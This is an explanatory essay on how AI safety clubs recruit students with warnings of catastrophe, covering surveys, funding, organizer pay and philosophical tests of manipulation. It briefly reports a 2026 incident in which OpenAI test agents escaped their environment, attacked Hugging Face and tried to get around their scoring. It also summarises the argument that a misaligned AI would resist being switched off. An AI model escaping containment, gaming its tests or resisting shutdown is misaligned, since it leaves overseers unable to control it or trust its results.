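# Using catastrophe messaging to recruit students into AI safety work

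## How students are recruited into AI safety work

AI safety work is research, policy work or advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The student clubs that recruit for it care mostly about preventing catastrophe, and above all about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophe messaging means recruitment that leads with the chance that AI will cause mass death, extinction or loss of human control. Not every club recruits this way, and many combine the warning with talk of interesting research or good careers.

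Most of the organizers who run the clubs, courses and retreats are students themselves. Many clubs grew out of student groups for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. Organizers and funders call their work field-building, which means increasing the number and quality of people in a field. The largest early funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now named Coefficient Giving. It began to prioritize existential risk from AI in 2016, when the subject offered little status or money. The Anchorage Daily News reported in July 2023 that the foundation had set out to build a pipeline of young people who would join the top companies and push for change from inside. By then it had put nearly half a billion dollars into that pipeline, which included think tanks, prizes, scholarships and YouTube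 channels.

### The catastrophe argument and what experts make of it

Recruits hear roughly this argument. Companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at almost every kind of thinking, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. Engineers train these systems but cannot inspect them to see what goals they will have, so a system may pursue something its makers never intended. Whatever its goal, having more resources and not being switched off would help it succeed. A capable enough system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to push people aside, even without malice, and it would not need a body to do so if it could hack, persuade people or design a virus. Meanwhile, people keep letting AI make more decisions. Popular versions of the argument appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) and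 the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The starkest version is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.

Some experts doubt the steps in this argument. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times article expect testing and monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, as people caught and fixed the Y2K bug, and they point out that an AI would still need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped design a freshman class on human extinction, told the Anchorage Daily News in 2023 that an AI takeover of the necessary computers was "not happening", because too many humans would remain involved for 20 or 30 years. A more technical objection is that today's language models may grasp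 human goals better than the argument assumes, because they learn from human writing.

Other objections concern the effects of the warnings or the motives behind them, and do not settle whether advanced AI is likely to kill people. Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, says that talk of extinction has "hijacked" the conversation and drawn attention from present harms such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. If she is right, a student may have better uses for her effort. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that present and speculative harms both arise because AI systems fail to behave as their programmers intended. Cynics add that the big companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that keeps smaller rivals out, in which case students would have reason to trust company warnings less.

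Recruiters tend to cite surveys of AI researchers about catastrophic risk. The latest large one comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. The mean was about 18%. Roughly half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and heard back from about a tenth, and it thinks the sample contains too few people from the leading companies.

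The Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts and practised forecasters for dated predictions and then scores them, gets lower estimates than AI Impacts. The Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published by Insider.gr, reports the institute's figures from late spring 2026 for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's people. The median AI expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record at such predictions, said 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. The two surveys ask about different events. AI Impacts sets no deadline and counts a permanent loss of power in which nobody dies. But killing a tenth of humanity is a lower threshold than killing everyone, and the institute's panels still give it a lower probability than AI Impacts' respondents give the worse outcome.

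Individual experts' estimates range much more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), though the people listed do not all mean the same thing by doom. One proposed explanation for the spread is that some experts know the subject better than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts least familiar with basic safety concepts are also the least concerned. Recruiters like this result because it suggests that reading the arguments produces concern, but the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried were more likely to read them.

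Estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most work are called timelines, and they matter to recruitment because a short timeline makes a career decision urgent. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2047 in the 2023 round. But when researchers were asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, and the survey team cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. A recruiter who quotes only 2042 omits the result that makes the decision seem less urgent.

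A Hindustan Times report of September 2026 fairly described the view that AI *will* cause extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts. Yet about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' sample see at least a one-in-ten chance of something comparably bad. Both statements are true, but a club can mislead students by citing either one alone. Concern about the pace of AI development is even more widespread. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

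### The usual route

Students usually first encounter AI safety work through a mailing list or an online video. In September 2022 Gabriel Mukobi, who had started Stanford's AI safety group that summer, emailed the university's student lists about a student-led seminar that carried course credit. He wrote that success with AI could mean a world without disease or poverty, and that failure could mean "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". He offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. The email did not mention effective altruism. His published plan for the group was a drawing of a tree, with a broad group of students as the soil and the most promising of them funnelled up the trunk. He would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect the group's reputation, which also kept away the people on campus best qualified to challenge its arguments.

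Four years later the pitch has hardly changed. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, the club at the University of Virginia, says on its website that an AI with "transformative benefits but also existential risks" could arrive sooner than expected. The club invited students to an interest meeting with dinner on August 26, 2026, and set the deadline for its introductory courses eleven days later, on September 6.

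Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares polled the audience before and after an event they held at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reports that the median estimate of existential risk, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70% among the 89 people who answered both times. Views changed most among newcomers, who are the people clubs invite. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their confidence grew more than any other group's. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, there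 was no comparison group, only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week.

After the talk, clubs offer an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course that lasts several weeks and, despite the name, is usually unpaid. Georgia Tech's lasts six weeks and takes more than 70 students each semester. Yale's lasts eight weeks and covers the core literature on safety and catastrophic risk. The Yale club admitted 25 students in autumn 2025 from a much larger pool of applicants, according to the Yale Daily News article *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*. Many clubs base their syllabus on the curricula of BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety online, so students at different campuses often read the same texts.

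Keen students then attend a retreat or conference. The Global Challenges Project holds three-day workshops on existential risk and pays students' expenses. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Global conferences, where newcomers meet people who already work in the field. The next step is a research programme. The best known is MATS, which matches applicants with experienced mentors. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, applied to MATS using what he had written up during the club's fellowship, and the programme connected him to further research money.

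The last step in recruitment is a job, and Georgia Tech's club has placed alumni at the AI company Anthropic, the policy institute RAND and the British government's AI Security Institute, among others. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) write that it is not uncommon for top talent to go from vague interest to full-time work in 6 to 12 months. They also cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on a career. Neither claim shows how likely a student is to get such a job, because the survey covered only people already in the field, and Chin and Rodskog were writing to attract founders for new clubs. Many students leave partway through, not always unhappily. Ishan Khire joined the Georgia Tech club after one meeting, took the fellowship, and through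 contacts he made there began research on protein structure with a faculty member.

Kairos, which split off from the Centre for Effective Altruism, now provides most of the support that university AI safety clubs receive. Its Pathfinder Fellowship gives club founders mentors, money and materials. Since July 2026, Kairos has also funded the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for potential founders at universities that have no club. Its leaders, Jason Chin (who founded the Virginia club) and Thomas Rodskog, search LinkedIn, Reddit and Discord, and ask readers to apply "a low bar" when referring students.

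Coefficient Giving has funded several stages of the route into AI safety work. Under its old name, it gave more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, supported dozens of student clubs and paid some of their leaders. It has also made large grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, BlueDot Impact and MATS. A student who meets four such organizations on the way to a job may think each has independently judged the danger to be real, even though one funder has backed them all.

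### How many clubs there are

In July 2023 the Anchorage Daily News counted about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe where AI safety groups had appeared in the previous year and a half. A later guide, based on the experience of organizers at 13 clubs, reported about 70 university groups, up from nearly none a few years before. In July 2026 Chin and Rodskog found groups at 37 of the top 100 American universities.

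These figures do not form a trend because each source counted something different. The newspaper counted new groups on two continents, the guide gave a rough total without listing countries, and Chin and Rodskog counted American universities from a ranked list they had compiled by hand. The difference between 70 and 37 therefore does not show a decline. The number of groups has grown since 2022 by any count, but the rate is unknown. The totals also depend on what qualifies as a safety group. Yale has three similarly named student AI clubs, and only one focuses mainly on long-term risk. The largest, with about 400 people on its mailing list in autumn 2025, is for students who want to build things.

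### September 2026 and the autumn after it

Until the summer of 2026, when the idea reached the news, most students who heard that AI might kill everyone heard it from a club, a book or a video. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, summarizes the outside investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to get around it. The incident did not threaten human survival, but it gave clubs a real example of how a system might do harm in pursuit of a trivial goal, which they had long explained with thought experiments.

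On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Soares told a reporter that his message "never broke containment until now". The Hindustan Times describes teenagers in Texas asking their father over dinner whether the world of *The Matrix* was coming soon.

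Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that an investigation by the news site Pirate Wires found that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had helped book Coxon's interviews, although he had denied on television working with third parties on his campaign. Pirate Wires did not challenge what he said about the risk. Coxon's history fits the clubs' theory badly. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of their standard texts, while still at school, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He later spent three years making AI models more capable, although a friend had tried to talk him out of it.

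Organizers who assume that a student worried about AI is worried about extinction will often be wrong. The University of Virginia scheduled a symposium on AI anxiety for November 18 and 19, with speakers including technology executives, mental health professionals and clergy. All 250 seats filled quickly, and a course on the same theme follows in spring, WVTF reported in *UVA conference to explore AI anxiety and how humans can better shape the future* (2026). Students there worry about jobs and the value of a degree at least as much as about extinction. Campus protests against AI have also mostly been about other issues. Higher Ed Dive's *How to navigate AI adoption* describes students objecting to surveillance cameras at Emory and to the use of AI to read names at Columbia's commencement. Omni's *Motståndsrörelsen mot AI växer på USA:s universitet*, a Swedish summary of a New York Times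 report, identifies the environment and military use as the main concerns.

On November 9, Coxon spoke to about 200 people at Stanford. Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that when the moderator asked what career advice he would give students, Coxon said those with technical ability had about a year to contribute at the leading AI companies before self-improving AI took over the work. After that, he said, "it's all politics for all of us". Two months earlier, he had resigned from Anthropic and written that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His deadline also assumes that AI will advance much faster than the surveys support, and a second-year student who believed it would have to leave university before graduating to act on it.

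## When a warning becomes manipulation

An organizer who repeats Coxon's one-year deadline to a second-year student may be manipulating her even if he believes the deadline and so isn't lying. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or distorts a person's judgement. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, and the disagreement matters a good deal when a message is both true and frightening.

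The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten ways Irving might get Tonya to do what he wants after reasons have failed. He might exaggerate the advantages of his option, warn her that her friends will scorn her, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or heighten a fear she has about her own plan. A recruiter comes close to the last of these when he tells a student planning a career in banking that she may not live to spend the money. But his use of fear does not settle whether he is manipulating her. The same entry gives graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking as an example of influence that does not seem manipulative, even when the viewer learns nothing new from them.

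### Rival definitions

Suppose an organizer accurately reports the 10% median from the AI Impacts survey to a group of students. He dwells on it until they are frightened, and he thinks the fear is warranted. He also leads with the figure because it brought in the most sign-ups last term, but he doesn't tell the students that. Has he manipulated them?

If manipulation must bypass reason completely, as people imagine hypnosis does, the recruiter has not manipulated the students, because they heard a claim and could think about it. Counting any non-rational influence as manipulation would cover what he did, but it would also cover dressing up for a job interview. Philosophers can avoid that result by treating emotions as part of reasoning, but then they still have to say which emotional appeals are fair, which is the question they wanted the definition to answer.

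A more usable version comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in how a person decides. Persuasion and coercion are both open, since people usually know when they are hearing an argument or a threat, and they can allow for an influence they know about. The forty students can see that the organizer is alarming them but not why he chose that figure, so this definition only partly clears him of manipulation. A friendly coffee chat could be worse if the organizer is following a script and logging the student's answers in a contact database, two practices that *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* criticizes as too plainly aimed at conversion. The definition doesn't fit nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people usually notice and still call manipulation. Susser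 and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at concealment, but that is hard to believe of a teenager who openly nags for a new phone.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from certain ideals for belief, desire and emotion. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Someone can manipulate another person in this sense while saying only true things. One of Noggle's examples is a charity that does not tell donors how much of their money goes to overheads. In another, Jack and his partner Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is afraid of losing her job, and Jack reminds her of the layoffs because she is easier to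 bully when she is anxious. Her fear is reasonable but has nothing to do with the holidays. A recruiter does much the same if he brings up extinction to settle whether a student should apply tonight or next week.

Noggle measures these ideals by what the influencer believes. He compares manipulation to lying, since someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but not lying. By this standard, the organizer has not manipulated the students, because he thinks their fear is warranted. Neither would a colleague who sincerely put the risk at 90% and tried to make students as frightened as he was. Noggle adds that such a person may still be at fault for being pushy or cruel, or for holding an unjustified view, like a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears. Jason Hanna, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on the other side, uses an objective standard, so the colleague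 would be manipulating students if the real danger were much smaller. But experts' estimates of extinction risk differ so much that nobody can apply that standard to it with much confidence.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators don't care whether their method shows the hearer reasons. Klenk imagines a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment, though she cares nothing for the environment and only wants their votes. Klenk counts the voters as manipulated even though they respond sensibly to good arguments. By this standard, the organizer may be manipulating students if he chose the 10% figure only to get sign-ups, even though the figure is accurate. If he also considered which facts would best explain the danger, he probably isn't. Marcia Baron similarly holds that it can be enough for manipulation that someone wants another person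 to do something and is reckless about how he brings it about.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it without being convinced. Most people who write about pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation. On this view, whether the message is true hardly matters. In recruitment, a pressure tactic is a way of getting agreement through haste, social penalties, flattery or dependence instead of reasons. Our organizer has put no pressure on anyone by giving an alarming talk, but he would if he then passed a sign-up sheet along the rows while everyone watched who signed it.

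### The case for frightening students

Soares has argued for years that people who fear AI should say so. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), he asks them to state what they actually believe "loudly and often".

The argument applies fairly strongly to students, who are deciding how to spend years of their lives. A student choosing between protein research and AI policy needs to know that many people who study AI think it could end in catastrophe. If the danger is real, fear is appropriate, as it is when a tornado is coming. Softening the message can even be manipulative by Noggle's definition. A recruiter who thinks the risk is 30% but advertises "fascinating research problems" to avoid scaring anyone off is leaving out what he considers most relevant. Baron also regards manipulativeness as an excess whose opposite is a vice,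 like letting a guest drive home drunk because it would be awkward to interfere.

This argument seems right, but it doesn't justify everything some recruiters might want to do. If recruiters should tell students how alarmed they are, they should also share their doubts, which bear on the same decision. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should not sound as if it were 90%. The argument is also weaker for minors, because it assumes an adult who can weigh bad news.

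Soares also says that listeners pick up social cues, so people who act as if the threat is obvious and serious are more likely to find that others take it seriously. Acting this way is harder to defend, because it persuades listeners partly through the speaker's confidence instead of his reasons. The danger is not obvious to newcomers or, on the survey evidence, to researchers. A commenter under *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, the copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to phrases like "we can all agree", which take the listener's assent for granted. A plain statement of belief leaves the listener free to disagree. An organizer can follow Soares in saying "I think this could kill us" without embarrassment, and still treat doubt as reasonable.

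### The case against

A critic can accept that the danger may be real and still object to recruiters' incentives and advantages over students. Recruiters gain when a student signs up, because their club grows and so does their standing with funders. They usually know more than the student does, and a student who has never heard of the AI Impacts survey cannot ask how many people answered it. Recruiters also choose the speaker, whether a sceptic gets to reply, and when to hand out the sign-up form, and at a retreat they control the setting for days.

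The first of these points is weak on its own, since a surgeon gains from operating and may still be right that the patient needs an operation. The recruiter should therefore tell the student about his interest, and she should get a second opinion. The gap in knowledge matters more because it obliges him to raise objections she can't yet raise herself. That gap may be smaller than it looks when the recruiter is a student organizer. Some organizers took the same course a year earlier and are passing on estimates they have never checked. They are sincere, so Noggle would not consider them manipulative, though Klenk might.

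Controlling the setting is the most serious of the three, because an honest warning does not require it. An organizer can tell students that AI might kill them and then let them go home and think about it.

Organizers can reply that climate groups, armies and medical charities also recruit on high stakes. That is a good answer to the claim that high stakes make a pitch manipulative, but armies and charities can also mislead or rush people, so the comparison does not show that any particular method is acceptable. The evidence also differs. A medical charity can show volunteers how many people a disease killed last year, and a climate group can point to measured warming. AI safety recruiters have to rely largely on forecasts of something that has never happened, from forecasters who disagree enormously, so students have to take more on trust. The comparison favours the student clubs in one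 respect, because a student who dislikes an introductory fellowship can simply stop attending, which a soldier cannot do.

Organizers might also say that no invitation can be neutral, because every invitation has to lead with something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence with an analogy: passengers on a crowded subway train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Similarly, having to lead with something does not entitle organizers to choose an opening that manipulates students.

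The hardest reply to answer comes from a recruiter who admits that he manipulates students but thinks the stakes justify it. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, an FBI interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and he seems justified. But on the common view that manipulation always counts against an act, the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work. The recruiter nearly always has an honest method to try, which is to explain why he is worried. He also knows much less than the interrogator about what his manipulation will achieve. The student may never reduce the danger, and may end up making AI models more capable, as Coxon did.

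A recruiter may say instead that the student will benefit. A teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class may leave her with more options than she had, but it would still have been better to persuade her.

### Four questions to ask

Noggle admits that outsiders can seldom tell whether someone is being manipulative. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, they would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what he expects his words to do. Noggle therefore wants people to examine their own intentions. That is sensible advice for an organizer, but it doesn't much help a parent or a university officer, who has to judge by what the organizer says and does. The definitions above suggest four questions that parents and university officers can ask too.

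1. **Is the claim true as stated, uncertainty included?** "AI will kill everyone" fails, even from someone who believes it. "I think AI will probably kill everyone, though most researchers give much lower odds" can pass.
2. **Does the message leave out anything that would change the hearer's mind?** No email can contain everything. The question is whether a typical student would decide differently if she knew what was missing.
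3. **Does the method depend on haste, isolation or social cost?** A deadline with a real reason behind it is not haste in this sense.
4. **Could the recruiter disclose the method without losing its effect?** This is the test for hidden influence. It also catches some of the carelessness that worries Klenk, because the recruiter has to imagine telling students why he chose the method.

A message can pass all four and still be unwise. Frightened students may act on a warning or turn away from it, a separate question that researchers have studied in experiments on fear appeals.

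### One invitation in four versions

Imagine a club that runs an eight-week introductory fellowship. It is unpaid, takes four hours a week and starts in three weeks. The club will run it again in January. Of last year's 50 participants, two now have paid jobs in AI safety. The organizer could invite students in any of four ways.

The plain email says that the organizers think AI could cause human extinction. It gives the 10% survey figure, along with the survey's low response rate and the lower odds from the Forecasting Research Institute's panels. It mentions the hours, the lack of pay, the January course and the two jobs, and says that the club hopes some participants will change career. Applications close in two weeks. The email is frightening, but the organizer could explain every choice in it without embarrassment. The club leads with extinction, for example, because that risk is why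 it runs the course.

The second email is the same except that applications close at midnight. The organizer chose midnight because students who sleep on the decision apply less often, and he will not read the applications for two weeks. Applications do close at midnight, so every sentence in the email is true. But the deadline works by rushing students, and it would stop working if he wrote "we chose midnight so that you would not think it over". The same deadline would be fine if the course started the next morning.

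The third goes back to the two-week deadline and opens by congratulating the student on a mathematics prize. She did win the prize, but the organizer finds something to praise in everyone on his list because students who get praise apply more often. Saying no is now slightly awkward, because it means disappointing someone who seems to have singled her out. That awkwardness would vanish if she knew about the other letters. He could write the same sentence fairly if the course needed mathematicians and he was writing only to them.

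The fourth message contains no time pressure or praise. It includes the survey figure and the low response rate but omits the forecasters' lower odds and the two jobs out of 50. A student who hoped the course would lead to a career might well decide differently if she knew about the jobs.

| Version | True, uncertainty included? | Nothing decisive missing? | Free of haste, isolation and social cost? | Would it survive disclosure? |
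|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Midnight deadline | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Praise | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Omission | Barely | No | Yes | No |

The fourth question is not enough on its own, even though it identifies the problem in all three altered emails. An organizer could openly tell a student that her housemates have all applied and will be hurt if she does not, and the pressure would work just as well. The third question would identify that problem. Another organizer could announce that extinction is certain and gladly explain that he says so because he believes it, in which case the first question would identify the problem.

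The omission is also the hardest of the three faults for a student to notice. She can see a midnight deadline and may suspect the praise, but she has no easy way to tell from the email that a figure has been left out. A university officer who wants to check for omissions has to compare the email with what the organizers know, such as their record of where past participants ended up.

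## Setting targets, pay and record-keeping

Even an honest organizer who wants sign-ups has a reason to omit the two jobs out of 50 from his email. The reason is stronger if his funder asks how many members he has, or if next year's money depends on the answer. A programme decides what to count, whom to pay and what to record about students before anyone speaks to them, and those decisions make some messages more tempting to send than others.

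### Counting committed members

Theo Hawking's 2022 essay *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* described the problem in effective altruism student groups, from which many AI safety clubs grew. The student groups were trying to produce "highly engaged" members, the movement's term for its most committed people.

Hawking objected to organizers who read newcomers a prepared script or logged one-to-one conversations in a contact database without asking. Many organizers did not find these practices strange. One admitted that it would be tempting to use any series of steps that could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher. Hawking thought organizers were persuading students when they should have been explaining ideas, and that some were running groups within months of first hearing about effective altruism.

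The essay draws on the experiences of Hawking and four friends. One friend liked the movement's ideas but got the sense from an introductory talk that she couldn't half-join, so she didn't join. Another raised objections in the first session of a fellowship because the organizers had asked for them. They thanked him, gave no satisfying reply, and went on building on the claims he had disputed. A third freely calls the movement a cult although, as far as Hawking knows, he has never been to one of its events. The fourth had just started work in a field the movement supports, in a city full of its members, and had never heard of an event that suited her. Hawking arrived at university already well read in these ideas, was put off by an offer of career-advice walks with a committee member, and was persuaded more by older members who never tried to convert anyone.

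Hawking's explanation is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The people who set the strategy pictured a larger, thoughtful and well-coordinated movement. By the time the plan reached a student organizer, it had shrunk to making other people enthusiastic and counting them at the end of the year. Committed members are easy to count, but nobody counts the student who comes to one talk, decides that the group is too zealous and warns her friends, because she seldom tells the organizers why she left. The error also grows, because if a method produces ten committed members a year and two of them become organizers who use it, their recruits will soon account for most of the movement's growth.

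Hawking imagines two students at their first session to show which people a group loses. Alice has argued with communists and crypto enthusiasts, and she expects people with a new world view to have arguments she can't answer on the spot, so she suspends judgement and disputes some assumptions. The facilitators thank her and carry on, and she is unimpressed. Bob came to university feeling aimless and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do. If he accepts the arguments, he gets important work and a close group of friends. He has no idea how he would tell if they were wrong, and he rather wants them to be right. An organizer with a target will spend his time on Bob. That may be sensible on any one evening, but over the years the group fills up with people like Bob and loses the people most likely to notice its mistakes.

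This evidence is testimony from one writer and a few friends, plus a model to explain it. It shows that the methods put off some able people who were otherwise sympathetic, but not how many. It also can't show whether students like Alice really leave more often than students like Bob, since nobody followed either kind. One commenter pointed out that it is just as easy to invent a sceptical Cindy who joins and an aimless Dennis who goes to another table at the freshers' fair. A Cambridge organizer gave a rough count from one fair, where people at a nearby table overheard about ten groups of three calling effective altruism a cult, out of 2,000 to 3,000 students who passed. That is slightly over 1%, but it includes only those who said so within earshot. Hawking's theory predicts that better figures will be hard to find, which is plausible, but their absence shouldn't count as support for the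 theory.

Hawking also partly exempts AI safety, conceding that one person who works on it is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who think it sounds important and stay where they are. Counting committed people may therefore suit an AI safety club better than a general effective altruism group. But Hawking argues that a few researchers do most of the valuable work and that those few reason unusually well, so a club that gives up careful thinkers to get more researchers could be trading its best recruits for its worst. Hawking only asserts this, though it isn't far-fetched. Hawking also noted that a survey of the movement's leaders had ranked five other talents, including policy, management and setting priorities, above AI expertise among those the movement lacked. In 2026 Kairos, the clubs' support organization, also said that the field was shorter of generalists than of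 researchers. Neither shortage proves that the clubs had driven such people away.

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, made a similar point in August 2023 in a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, an essay by a Columbia club president who had resigned. He wrote that a local group can track the number of new AI safety researchers far more easily than the number of people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, mainly to keep it from taking over effective altruism. One commenter warned that separate groups could make people's thinking even narrower, because those who disagreed would stop meeting. Another asked whether AI safety had to be a movement at all, since global health mostly isn't one.

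Effective altruism and AI safety clubs have since separated on campuses, and different organizations support each. *AI safety field building vs EA CB* reports that at universities with both, the AI safety groups got more engagement, and from people with more relevant skills. The separation is an improvement for students, who can tell an AI safety club's conclusion from its name. It doesn't solve the counting problem, because a club built around one answer has even less reason to reward a member who reaches a different one.

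Kairos (2026) reports that about 80 people took full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after going through its programmes. An AI agent searched for what past participants were doing, and staff then checked each case. Jobs are a better target than committed members, because an employer has to be convinced as well as an organizer. But a jobs target can still reward haste. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising people took one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because they feel more urgency, and it mentions people dropping out of university to start sooner. The count leaves out students who drop out and don't get one of these jobs.

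### What organizers earn

The Washington Post article that the Anchorage Daily News carried in July 2023 drew wide attention to organizers' pay. It reported that Open Philanthropy's new fellowship could pay an undergraduate leader $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and that a group could get $100,000 a year for expenses. Alongside Gabriel Mukobi's plan to "funnel" promising Stanford students up through his group, these figures made campus recruitment look like well-paid work.

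The critics quoted in the article mostly attacked the movement's ideas and habits. They called it unscientific and said its claims could sound more like religion than research. Paul Edwards, the Stanford fellow who doubts an AI takeover, said that members reviewed one another's writing on shared forums and bypassed academia. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, attributed the movement's influence to social structures for exchanging ideas, with donors giving student leaders plenty of resources. The funder's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that others had neglected these risks partly because they seemed speculative, and compared the risks to pandemics before the coronavirus. His reply gives a reason to fund work on the subject, but doesn't address whether paying students changes how they recruit.

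The $80,000 figure is misleading by itself. In a forum thread, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy explained that a student might get that much for taking a year off to organize full-time in an expensive city. Most grants were much lower, and student groups and courses had received under 5% of the half billion dollars in the headlines. One typical club spent about $7,500 a year, mostly on food and a retreat. A later page from Open Philanthropy gives the American rate for part-time undergraduates as $21 to $27 an hour. Most grantees worked 15 hours a week or less. Someone who worked 15 hours a week over a 30-week academic year would have earned roughly $9,500 to $12,000, which is good pay for a student job but far below a professional salary.

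The pay was still odd by campus standards, since students usually run clubs for nothing. The Columbia president called his own pay outrageous and expected a hostile article if the campus newspaper found out. He said that the money had not made him take the role more seriously, and he doubted that it bought much extra work from others, most of whom came from wealthy backgrounds. He wanted funders to pay only students who needed it, or to cut the rate to something like $15 an hour. A commenter on his essay worried that an organizer who expects more money for promoting AI safety than for promoting a broader set of causes may gradually come to believe in it, because taking money to promote something he doubts is uncomfortable. Noggle's definition of manipulation would not cover him, since by then he would be sincere.

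Jessica McCurdy, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism's university team, replied that stipends let some organizers give much more time. As a student she had worked several part-time jobs, and a stipend let her spend that time on her group instead. In her last semester she didn't need the money and turned it down. Her team found financial need hard to assess, so it made organizers ask for a stipend instead of offering one by default. It also held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that organizers had met its requirements.

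Holding money back protects donors, but it ties an organizer's income to somebody else's list of tasks, so what is on the list matters a good deal. For 2024–2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Updates on CEA’s Pilot University Program* listed introductory fellowships, one-to-one meetings with the most engaged members, and help in getting members to conferences as core activities, so an organizer who did them all conscientiously would spend a lot of time with Bob.

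Open Philanthropy surveyed the organizers it paid, and their answers fit McCurdy's account better than the Columbia president's. According to Open Philanthropy (2024), stipends gave a substantive but not enormous boost to motivation, hours and self-reported effectiveness, and some people could not have organized without them. The respondents were receiving the money, so they had some reason to think it well spent. They also said that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention them.

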